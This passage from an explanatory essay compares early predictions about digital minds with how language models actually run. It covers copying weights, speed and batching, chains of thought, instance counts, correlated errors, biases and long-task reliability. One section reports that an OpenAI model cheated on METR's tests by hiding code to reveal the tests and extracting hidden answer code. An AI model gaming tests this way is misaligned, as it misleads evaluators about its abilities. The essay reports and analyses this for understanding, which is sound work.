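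The second view is right about the method, which matters in practice because people can observe improvement through research and choose to stop it, whereas a program that rewrites itself might not give them the chance. But the danger in the old prediction came from the feedback, not the self-knowledge. If r is above 1 and people's share of the work keeps shrinking, progress could accelerate even though no person or machine involved understands how the networks think. On the evidence so far, the models have made research at one company somewhat faster, and people still do or direct the parts that limit its pace.

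## Copies and speed: running large models since 2020

People can copy a trained network or move it to faster chips without understanding how it works, so the problems with editing weights don't arise. Bostrom and the others listed copying and speed as separate advantages, but anyone who runs a large model has to trade one against the other, because the same hardware can run either a few instances quickly or many slowly.

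### Copying a trillion weights

In October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of its language model Mistral Large 4 for anyone to download. Mistral (2026) gives the model's size as 1.05 trillion weights, of which 52 billion are active for each token. Engineers call this design a mixture of experts. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, most of the weights belong to 128 blocks, the experts, and at each step the network uses four of them plus one that all tokens share. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had a sixth as many weights but used all of them for every token.

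At one byte per weight, the file is 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 × 10¹² bits. A link that carries 100 gigabits a second transfers it in

8.4 × 10¹² / 10¹¹ = 84 seconds

Each machine that has the file can send it on, so the number of copies can double every 84 seconds. Ten doublings take 14 minutes and produce 1,024 copies. Sotala compared copying a digital mind with the 18 years it takes to raise a child, and his list was right on this point.

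Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model's 1,050 gigabytes of weights alone need 14 H100s. In practice engineers would probably use 16, because the chips usually come in machines of eight. A compressed version, with roughly four bits per weight, takes up about 610 gigabytes. According to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*, Mistral asks for four of Nvidia's newer B200 or B300 chips to run it. Others have compressed the model to 233 gigabytes, but nobody has published how much ability it loses.

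Instances of a model on the same chips can share one set of weights, so starting another usually doesn't require copying the file. Each instance needs extra memory only for its own context. Emulations couldn't share as much for long, because an emulated brain would store what it learned in its synapses, and two copies with different experiences would need separate storage for whatever had changed. Language models are easier to multiply than the minds on the old lists, but only because their weights don't change while the models run.

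### One fast instance or many slower ones

To produce a token, the chips have to read the active weights from memory, and for a single instance this takes longer than the arithmetic. An H100 can read at most 3.3 terabytes a second, so 16 of them can read 52.8. If they divide the work evenly, the ceiling for one instance of Mistral Large 4 is

52.8 × 10¹² / (52 × 10⁹) ≈ 1,015 tokens per second

A single instance wastes most of the chips' capacity for arithmetic. Companies therefore use batching, in which the chips read a weight once and apply it to the tokens of many instances in the same pass. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, worked out how far this can go. Suppose that a network uses all N of its weights for every token and runs on one chip. Reading the weights takes pN/B seconds, where p is the number of bytes per weight and B is the number of bytes the chip reads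 per second. The arithmetic for b instances takes 2Nb/C seconds, where C is the number of operations per second, because each weight requires one multiplication and one addition. The two times are equal when

b = pC / 2B

With two-byte weights, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so b is about 300. In this simple model, adding instances doesn't slow the others until there are more than b of them, after which each new instance slows them all.

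In a mixture of experts, the slowdown starts much earlier, because different tokens need different experts and the chips have to read all of them. If each token picks its experts at random, b instances of Mistral Large 4 between them use a share of

1 − (1 − 1/32)ᵇ

of the experts, since each token uses 4 of the 128. The table applies this formula to the 16 chips. It ignores the time they spend exchanging results and reading the instances' contexts, so the speeds are upper limits.

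| Instances | Weights read per pass | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 GB | 1,015 | 1,015 |
| 10 | 300 GB | 176 | 1,760 |
| 100 | 1,007 GB | 52 | 5,200 |
| 200 | 1,048 GB | 50 | 10,100 |

Running a hundred instances instead of one cuts each instance's speed by about 95% and multiplies total output by five. With a hundred instances, the chips are already reading nearly every expert, so adding another hundred slows each instance by only 4%.

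Real systems lose more speed per instance. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a test by Zhuang and colleagues in which the cost per token fell by a factor of 2.6 when the number of simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 48. If the hardware's hourly cost stayed the same, six times as many instances produced 2.6 times as much output per hour, so each ran at about 43% of its earlier speed.

Speed can be expensive in Erdil's full model, which includes the delays between chips. On H100s, a single instance of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 can reach at most about 215 tokens a second, using 14 chips. A more economical arrangement runs 247 instances on 54 chips, at 116 tokens a second each. At Erdil's rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the fast instance costs $28 an hour, some sixty times as much as each slower one, which costs about 44 cents and runs at more than half the speed.

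People pay for speed, though not at that rate. Erdil found that the speeds companies offered in 2024 made sense if customers valued a token roughly in proportion to the cube of its speed, so a token arriving twice as fast would be worth about eight times as much.

### Why one instance can't run much faster

Engineers can speed up an instance by dividing each layer among more chips, but the chips then have to combine their partial results before they can go on. Erdil counts four such exchanges per layer. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights, has 80 layers, which makes 320 exchanges for every token. Each takes at least 6.8 microseconds, and starting the next calculation takes about 4 more:

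320 × 10.8 microseconds ≈ 3.5 milliseconds

So even with infinitely fast memory, the model could not make more than about 290 passes a second. Chips also take longer to exchange data when there are more of them, and Erdil estimates that this model would run fastest on 24 H100s.

Bostrom listed fast internal signals as an advantage, and in one sense computers have it, since a signal crosses five metres of cable in about 25 nanoseconds. But that is a tiny part of the 6.8 microseconds the exchange takes, most of which is spent starting and coordinating it. The speed of light may not limit the size of a digital mind for a long time, but how fast the mind runs already depends on how well its parts communicate.

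Delays are far longer between ordinary homes, which is a problem for Sotala's estimate of 12,000 copies on hijacked computers. In his estimate, each mind runs across about 29 machines. If a message between homes takes 20 milliseconds, 320 exchanges take 6.4 seconds per token. Giving each machine a few successive layers reduces this to 28 handovers, or 0.56 seconds, so an instance would still write fewer than two tokens a second. The machines could process other instances' tokens while they waited, so such a network might run many copies, but they would all be slow.

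Better chips have raised top speed only modestly. Erdil estimates that the top speed of Llama 3 70B rises from 105 tokens a second on Nvidia's V100 chip to 132 on its successor, the A100, and 152 on the H100, a gain of 45% over two generations. The number of chips needed to reach top speed falls from 102 to 24, so the newer chips have done more to make copies cheaper than to make them faster. Larger models are also slower. Erdil finds that, as a rule of thumb, speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of weights when a network uses all of them, so a model four times as large runs at half the speed.

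Specialized chips can run large models faster than H100s. Groq's chips keep the weights in fast memory beside the arithmetic units and read up to 80 terabytes a second, 24 times as much as an H100. In 2024 Groq's service was two to three times as fast as the best service on Nvidia hardware. Each chip holds only about 230 megabytes, so Mistral Large 4 would need more than 4,500 of them at one byte per weight. Cerebras, which makes a single chip out of a whole silicon wafer, announced in November 2024 that it had run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 969 tokens a second, compared with Erdil's ceiling of 122 for that model on H100s.

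Software can also produce more than one token per pass. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass. A rule for accepting or replacing the guesses ensures that the text comes out with the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. If the large model accepts each guess with probability a, and the small one makes g guesses, a pass yields on average

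(1 − aᵍ) / (1 − a)

tokens. With a = 0.8 and g = 5, that is about 3.4. Suppose that a pass takes 10 milliseconds in the large model and 1 in the small one. Five guesses and a check then take 15 milliseconds, or about 4.5 per token instead of 10. Erdil's figures for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B already include this trick.

The 01.me blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support* (2026) takes 100 tokens a second as the typical measured speed of the leading models of early 2026. That is perhaps 75 words a second, about thirty times as fast as people talk. This is within Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times human speed, but far below the factor of ten million between the speed of a processor's clock and that of a neuron.

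### A hundred steps, then one token

A single pass through a language model takes few successive steps. Hugging Face's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B NVFP4* lists 88 layers for one of Mistral's models, and few large models have many more than a hundred. The layers run one after another, so a pass has about as many successive steps as Bostrom allowed the brain in half a second. At 100 tokens a second, a model with 88 layers runs 8,800 steps a second, or 44 times a neuron's 200 firings. This comparison is very rough because nobody knows how many firings one layer is equivalent to.

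Some problems seem to need more steps than that. If a conjuror hides a ball under one of five cups and makes a thousand swaps, two cups at a time, following the ball swap by swap takes a thousand steps. Working out the combined effect of each pair of swaps, then of each pair of pairs, and so on, takes only log₂(1,000), or about ten, rounds. But nobody knows a shortcut for other problems, such as putting a number through a good scrambling formula a thousand times.

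The computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a network with a fixed number of layers, if it must answer immediately, can solve only problems that can be solved in a fixed number of parallel rounds, however long the input. If a widely held conjecture is true, such a network cannot track the cups through ever longer lists of swaps. In 2023 they proved that letting the network write intermediate text first largely removes this limit. It can track the cups if it writes a number of intermediate tokens proportional to the length of the list. If the number of tokens can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, the network can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows the same way.

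Developers call this intermediate text a chain of thought. Within a pass, information moves only upwards through the layers, but the token chosen at the top joins the context and enters at the bottom on the next pass. The model can therefore write down where the ball is after each swap and continue from there. This takes one pass per token, or somewhat fewer with speculative decoding. If each swap takes one token, a thousand swaps take ten seconds at 100 tokens a second, while an ordinary processor could compute the result in a few millionths of a second.

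The proofs concern what some set of weights could do, and training may not find those weights. The limits are also less severe for inputs of ordinary length. In 2025 Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a network can follow the cups without writing anything if its depth grows with the logarithm of the list's length, as the pairing shortcut suggests. Eighty layers might be enough for very long lists. Still, developers now train their leading models to write long chains of thought, which makes the models much better at hard mathematics and programming.

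A language model can read faster than it writes, because the whole text already exists and the chips can process its tokens in parallel. Erdil calculated that input tokens should therefore cost about a third as much as output tokens. Mistral's prices for Mistral Large 4 have exactly this ratio, at $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens. A model's speed advantage over people is therefore much larger when it reads a book than when it works through a proof.

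Chains of thought also changed what extra hardware is good for. Yudkowsky expected an AI to absorb new machines and become a bigger mind, but adding chips doesn't add weights to a trained network. Developers normally have to train a new network to get a larger one. Extra chips do let a network's owner have it think for longer, or run many attempts at a problem and pick the best.

### Fast text and finished work

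Jarred Sumner used instances of Claude to translate Bun, a program he created that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The port took 11 days. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, as he notes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026).

According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI*, 64 instances worked in four groups of 16 and translated 535,496 lines in about two days. If a line is ten tokens long and an instance writes 100 tokens a second, the bare typing would take

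5.4 × 10⁶ / (64 × 100) ≈ 840 seconds

or 14 minutes. The real job took about two hundred times as long. Each change went through two adversarial reviews, and the instances presumably spent much of the time reading the old code and reasoning about it. Sumner had also forbidden slow commands, including Rust's standard build tool, so the instances wrote the entire program without compiling it. At the end nothing compiled, and fixing about 1,600 errors took another 12 hours.

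The result is still remarkable, because a small human team would surely have needed much longer than 11 days. But the task suited the machines unusually well. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, the work could be divided by file, and a compiler could catch many mistakes. A team designing a new product has none of these advantages and often has to wait for people to try it.

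Human review of code has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports. How much this matters is disputed. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of AI progress by making its staff more productive would take about ten times the fourfold productivity gain it had observed, or about fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that speeding up their labour fivefold would be enough. By Amdahl's law, a modest difference in the share of time taken up by staff labour could explain this gap, since the fortyfold figure would follow from a share of 51% and the fivefold figure from 62.5%.

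A later estimate by METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI systems, suggests that progress has in fact sped up considerably. METR studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, mostly by helping researchers, since it cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. A doubling is large for a research company, but it is far smaller than the ratio between a model's writing speed and a person's.

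### How many run, and what limits the number

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents (instances that can use tools and work through long tasks) were running at any moment on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to a company disclosure reported by Raj in *AI is now building AI*. This is a lower limit for one company, since it excludes agents on Anthropic's other platforms and all agents run by its customers.

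The hardware could support many more. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI had enough computing power for tens of millions of digital workers, although only on a narrow set of tasks. An older method divides the available computing power by that of a human brain. Denain and colleagues put OpenAI's capacity at 10²⁵ operations a day and the brain's at 10¹⁵ a second, which gives

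10²⁵ / (86,400 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 116,000 workers

or about 500 times fewer than their own estimate. Much of the gap probably arises because a language model needs far less computing than that. At two operations per active weight, Mistral Large 4 writes 100 tokens a second with

2 × 52 × 10⁹ × 100 ≈ 10¹³ operations a second

This is also the figure Sotala assumed for one mind in 2012, when nobody knew the right number. His guess no longer looks reckless, but the match doesn't prove him right, because an instance of Mistral Large 4 can't do everything he expected of a digital mind.

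Estimates of the number of "workers" depend heavily on how a worker is defined. The post on 01.me estimates only 6.8 million for the whole world in early 2026. It defines a worker's monthly output as 57.6 million tokens, the amount produced by writing without pause for 160 hours. If a month of human work takes a tenth as many tokens, the same chips would count as ten times as many workers.

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives an October 2026 figure of 33 to 171 million agents that could run frontier models at once on the memory chipmakers will have shipped through 2027. With efficient open models, the number would be in the billions. Karnofsky imagined several hundred million copies around 2036, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *Counting AGIs*, expected perhaps 100 million human-equivalents once AI reaches the human level. The hardware to run that many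 copies may exist before any model can do a person's whole job.

Epoch AI starts from memory because it often runs out first. While an instance works, the chips store numbers for every token in its context so that they don't have to process the text again. Erdil says DeepSeek-V3 needs about 60 kilobytes per token, or 6 gigabytes for a context of 100,000 tokens. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and the weights of Mistral Large 4 take up 1,050. If this model needed as little per token as DeepSeek-V3, the remaining 230 gigabytes would hold 38 such contexts. If it needed 360 kilobytes, Erdil's figure for the older Mistral Large 2, they would hold six. The chips also have to read the stored numbers again for every new token, so an instance with a long history is slower and more expensive than one that has just started.

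Memory now accounts for nearly two thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Chip factories are expanding, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026. Even so, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* (2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The biggest AI companies can expand their computing power faster than the world's supply grows only while others have chips they can buy or rent. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI expects this limit to constrain them within a few years.

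Better software, however, makes models cheaper to run. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or roughly 13-fold a year. Each year, a fixed budget can therefore run many more instances at the previous year's level of performance. Companies have so far used much of that gain for more capable models and longer chains of thought, which is one reason they are short of chips even though the cost per token keeps falling.

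### A thousand copies, five opinions

If a company runs a thousand instances of one model, it gets a thousand workers with the same training and the same weaknesses. Whether they work well together is a separate matter, but even their independent answers are worth less than those of a thousand different experts. Suppose that each instance estimates some quantity, that their errors are equally large on average, and that ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Averaging n estimates is then as good as averaging

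n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, a thousand instances are worth about five independent estimates, and a million are still worth only five. This puts a number on the old worry about a billion Einsteins who all ignore quantum physics.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company or with the same design had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they shared neither. Some of this overlap may come from the questions, since some wrong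 answers are plausible enough to mislead people too. Whatever the cause, shared errors make it harder to use one model to check another's work.

The evidence about open-ended writing is weaker. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that different models produce strikingly similar text even when a question has no single right answer. In its best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and their responses formed two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined the responses in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind* and found that they did not collapse into two clusters. They also objected that the original study had compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, since two essays about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe, whoever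 writes them. Some similarity remained after allowing for this, and Schaeffer and colleagues left open whether the hivemind is real, but they found that changing the prompt reliably made the responses more varied.

That last result matters for copies too. A company can make its instances less alike by giving them different instructions, documents or methods. But if all the instances learned a false belief from the same training data, most changes of prompt won't remove it.

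Running identical copies also has practical benefits. If a company finds that one instance mishandles a certain kind of invoice, the others probably do too, and one round of fine-tuning can correct them all. No employer can correct its human staff this way. But an attacker who finds a sentence that tricks one instance can use it against thousands of others the same day.

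## Human biases and lapses in models trained on human text

Many of the mistakes that copies of a model share came from people. In the old lists, by contrast, Sotala counted biases among the "human handicaps" that digital minds could escape, Muehlhauser and Salamon expected improved rationality, and Bostrom pointed out that processors don't tire. These expectations fit a designed AI, whose makers could leave the flaws out. The makers of a trained network don't choose one by one which human habits it learns.

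### How a network learns a bias

People like a medical treatment better when they hear that 90% of patients survive than when they hear that 10% die. This is a framing effect, because the two sentences mean the same thing. Suppose that in the training text, 70% of writers recommend the treatment after the first wording and 30% after the second, and that both wordings are equally common. A network that ignores the wording and gives a recommendation a probability of 50% each time has an average error of ln 2, or about 0.693. A network that reproduces the difference has an average error of

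−0.7 ln(0.7) − 0.3 ln(0.3) ≈ 0.611

Gradient descent favours a network that reproduces human biases, because it better predicts what people write. A network can learn anchoring this way. People tend to make higher estimates after seeing a high number, even an irrelevant one, so a network that does the same predicts their estimates better.

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built 30,000 tests for 30 cognitive biases and ran them on 20 models. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people in more detail in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They gave 22 realistic dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to several language models, which either advised on the decision or answered as if they were participants. In dilemmas that set self-interest against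 the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people, though a model gives up nothing by recommending a sacrifice. In dilemmas that set cost-benefit reasoning against a moral rule, people preferred doing nothing to acting, which is called omission bias, and the models showed this bias more strongly.

Cheung and colleagues found the same omission bias in a second study with 490 people. All the models except GPT-4o also had a bias that the people did not. They tended to answer "no" even when rewording the question reversed what "no" meant. For example, such a model would tend to answer no if a woman asked whether she should tell her brother about a diagnosis, and also if she asked whether she should keep it from him.

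The second result is more damaging to the hope of improved rationality. A strong preference for inaction need not be a mistake, since some moral philosophers think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, but no moral theory makes the right action depend on which way round a question is phrased. People lack this second habit, so imitation can't easily explain it. A likelier source is fine-tuning, in which developers teach a model to be cautious and to turn down some requests. Both studies are dated, however. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, and developers have since trained their leading models to reason at length before answering.

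A chain of thought lets a model write down that 90% surviving and 10% dying are the same thing. Models can do better than most people on the standard puzzles about bias, but their training data include textbooks that explain those puzzles, so a high score is weak evidence that a model would avoid the same mistake in an unfamiliar setting. Models still lag in judgment more generally. In tests that METR published in November 2026, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

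Sotala supposed that a digital mind could edit a biased shortcut directly, but nobody can yet do this reliably by changing a neural network's weights. Copying allows a cruder remedy. A user can ask one instance a question, ask a fresh instance the same question framed the other way, and distrust the advice if the answers conflict. This catches framing effects and the habit of answering "no", but it would miss omission bias, because both instances would favor inaction.

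### Why performance falls on long tasks

A model answers its millionth customer with the same weights as its first, so in one sense it never tires. But an instance can still get worse during a single task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a repetitive task that requires almost no cleverness. The prompt assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by the fifteenth even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

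Some decline is inevitable if a single error spoils the result. When each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of completing a task falls to s after

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. For s = 0.5, an accuracy of 99% per step gives 69 steps and an accuracy of 99.9% gives 693. An improvement that would hardly be visible in a test of single steps therefore makes possible a task ten times as long.

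The models' accuracy at each turn fell as they went on, so they did worse than a constant error rate would predict. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with made-up ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, many models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so a long context by itself lowers accuracy somewhat. The more errors the history contained, the worse the next answers were. Models with over 200 billion weights were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy.

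Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A plausible explanation is that training had taught the models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and the most likely continuation of a page of wrong sums is another wrong sum. Telling a model to check its answers did not completely solve the problem. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not have the problem, and were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the history was wrong as when every one was correct. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers, which may explain the difference.

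Written reasoning also let models complete longer tasks in a single turn. Even very large models could not reliably add more than about six numbers without it. With written reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors are independent, GPT-5's result implies about one mistake in 10,000 additions. Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may depend less on written reasoning. A September 2026 forum post, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, gave a baseline estimate that this recent OpenAI model can do half of the tasks that take a person 7.2 hours without written reasoning, but the uncertainty range runs from 13 minutes to no upper limit.

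For models that don't reason first, deleting the earlier turns reduced self-conditioning. This resembles Sotala's idea of restarting a tired emulation from a rested copy, but it is much easier because the software only has to open a new instance with a summary of the work so far. The new instance lacks whatever the summary leaves out. An agent that has spent six hours tracking down a fault may have ruled out a cause without noting it, and its replacement will investigate that cause again.

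None of this resembles boredom, and freedom from boredom may be an advantage. Yudkowsky expected that even a fairly weak AI could help its programmers by making small improvements they found too dull to bother with. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that the company's agents completed on their own 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. Monitoring a training run is tedious for a person, but it may also be the easiest of these tasks.

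### Ability and reliability

METR, the evaluation group that studied Anthropic's progress, measures how long a task can be before AI agents start to fail at it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs for it, not the time the agent takes. METR fits a curve to each model's results, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. It wants work that can't be divided up, such as debugging a system in which each repair reveals a new fault.

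Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports. Its 80% horizon was only about 3 hours. If h is the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task and β sets how steeply success declines. Taking h as 16 hours and P(3) as 0.8 gives β ≈ 0.83. The same curve then predicts 90% success at about 70 minutes and 99% success at about 4 minutes. An employer who can check the work and throw away half of it can therefore use the model on far longer tasks than one who has to trust every result.

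The 4-minute figure shows how steep the trade-off is, but it isn't a measurement. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that the curve fits badly for short tasks. Across 228 tasks and 26 AIs, tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AIs than tasks that took 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with human time, so going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is a much bigger achievement than going from 3 minutes to 30.

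Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, METR's estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. One was to design a new test for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful.

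When a model fails half the time, many of the failures come from tasks it can't do at all, rather than from slips on tasks it can do. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, around the length at which it succeeds half the time. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the task again helps with the mixed third if someone can recognise a correct answer, but more copies or more attempts do little for the third on which it always fails.

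Models also cut corners, which none of the lists predicted for tireless minds. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same standard software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's 50% horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR counted such runs, and METR trusted neither figure. A bored employee might cheat to finish early, whereas a model that has practised on automatically scored problems may cheat because training reinforced whatever raised the score. METR adds that the instructions in the test software can affect how often models cheat.

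AI agents succeed less often in ordinary work. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of the company's research tasks estimated to take 2 to 4 hours and 35% of those estimated to take 4 to 8 hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. Naam argues from data like these in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. He writes that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict.

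He is right about the level. METR itself says its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that agents do considerably worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks do. His forecast is harder to accept in full, because unaided success on the 2-to-4-hour tasks doubled in seven months. But growth has been fast at a 50% success rate and slow at 80%. That is a good reason to treat the two separately, since much of a worker's economic value depends on whether someone else has to check the work.

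### Exact chips and inexact models

A language model asked for 4,817 × 6,392 may give the correct answer, 30,790,264, or a number close to it. A model the size of Mistral Large 4 performs about 100 billion multiplications and additions for each token of the answer. The chip carries these out reliably, but they operate on the model's weights and internal states, and none of them need be the multiplication in the question. A pocket calculator would get the answer right every time with a tiny fraction of the work.

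Giving a product without written steps is hard because the model writes the leftmost digits first, and these can depend on carries from the digits on the right. It has to work out much of the product in one forward pass, using whatever procedure training produced, and that procedure only had to make correct digits likely. Writing out the steps helps, but the model can make a mistake at each one.

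Recall is inexact for a similar reason. The computer stores the weights perfectly, but they contain no entry where the software could look up, say, the date of a minor treaty. The model produces a likely date, which may be wrong if the training text seldom mentioned the treaty. The computer also stores the text in the context word for word, but the model can still pick out the wrong part of it. In Sinha and colleagues' task, models were much more accurate when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them than when they had to do both.

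Developers get around this by letting the model call ordinary programs. A few lines of code could keep Sinha and colleagues' running total for a million turns without an error. The gain can be large even when a program does only part of the job. At 99% accuracy per step, a task of 100 steps succeeds 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of the time. If a program does 90 of the steps and the model needs one extra step to call it, the success rate rises to 0.99¹¹, or about 90%. Developers also let models call databases and search engines to get around lapses in recall.

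Sinha and colleagues point out that much reasoning is too fuzzy to write as a program, and that a model can choose the wrong tool or call it incorrectly. For example, a model that mistakes a monthly rent for a yearly one will get a wrong answer even if the tool calculates correctly.

Yudkowsky's warning against crediting a mind with the strengths of its hardware has held up very well. He imagined a machine that bungles long division on a perfect chip, and such machines are now everyday products. A long or error-filled context can also distract a language model, though it would not distract an ordinary program. The warning is less useful as a guide to what a whole system can do, because a model can use tools much faster than a person can use a calculator. It can write a program, run it and read the result in seconds, hundreds of times in one task. Exactness has therefore survived mostly in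 the programs around the model, and the model benefits only when it calls them at the right moment with the right numbers.

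## Shared memory and direct communication between copies

Instances of one model start with the same knowledge but then deal with different customers, read different documents and hit different dead ends. Bostrom expected a billion copies to pool such experience every hour. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that trained networks already pool what they learn in a way that brains can't.

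Hinton (2023) points out in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that digital computers keep software separate from hardware. People can run the same model on many machines, so thousands of copies can each train on different data and share what they learn by averaging their weight changes. He contrasts this with analog hardware that, like biological hardware, computes using the peculiarities of its own parts. What such a machine has learned is lost when it fails unless a newer machine has learned to mimic its outputs, and he calls this kind of education "a slow and painful process".

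### Averaging during training

Suppose that N copies have the same weights w. Copy i works out its gradient gᵢ, the rate at which its error changes with each weight, on its own batch of text. The copies then average their gradients and all take the same step:

g = (1/N) Σ gᵢ

w ← w − ηg

If three copies compute gradients of 0.6, −0.2 and 0.2 for some weight, the average is 0.2, and with a learning rate of η = 0.01 all three lower that weight by 0.002. They stay identical and can repeat the step on new text. When the batches are equally large, the gradient of the average error equals the average of the gradients, so the copies take the same step a single copy would take after reading all N batches.

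Averaging gradients across many copies lets developers get through trillions of tokens in months, and Hinton gives it as the reason chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. The copies save time but not data, since a single copy could reach the same weights given centuries. However many copies there are, they take only one step of learning each time they average their gradients. Adding copies makes the direction of that step more accurate, because averaging reduces the random error from individual batches. If the batches are independent, this error is divided by the square root of the number of copies, so a hundred times as many copies make the direction ten times as accurate.

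Copies of a neural network can exchange far more information than people can by speaking. In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits when they average their weights. A link of 100 gigabits a second carries that in ten seconds, while a spoken sentence conveys a few hundred bits at most.

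Copies share weight changes only during training. An instance that answers customers has no weight changes to share, so if a customer tells it that a hotel has closed, no other instance learns of it. Hinton explains well how models come to know so much, but his argument doesn't cover what they learn in deployment.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, applies the idea to companies in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He imagines Google run by "mega-Sundar", an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which sends out specialised copies and reabsorbs what they learn from every customer conversation and engineering decision. It does this through written summaries, shared internal states or "surgical modification" of the weights. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again", because the models pass internal states directly, as the layers of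 one network already do.

He is writing about future systems that can do basically anything a person can, and he is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. That estimate is much more cautious than the essay's talk of perfect knowledge transfer. All three of his methods already exist in some form, so researchers can check how far they go. Surgical modification is the least ready, because edited models often fail to update the facts that should follow from the edit.

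### What copies can share within an hour

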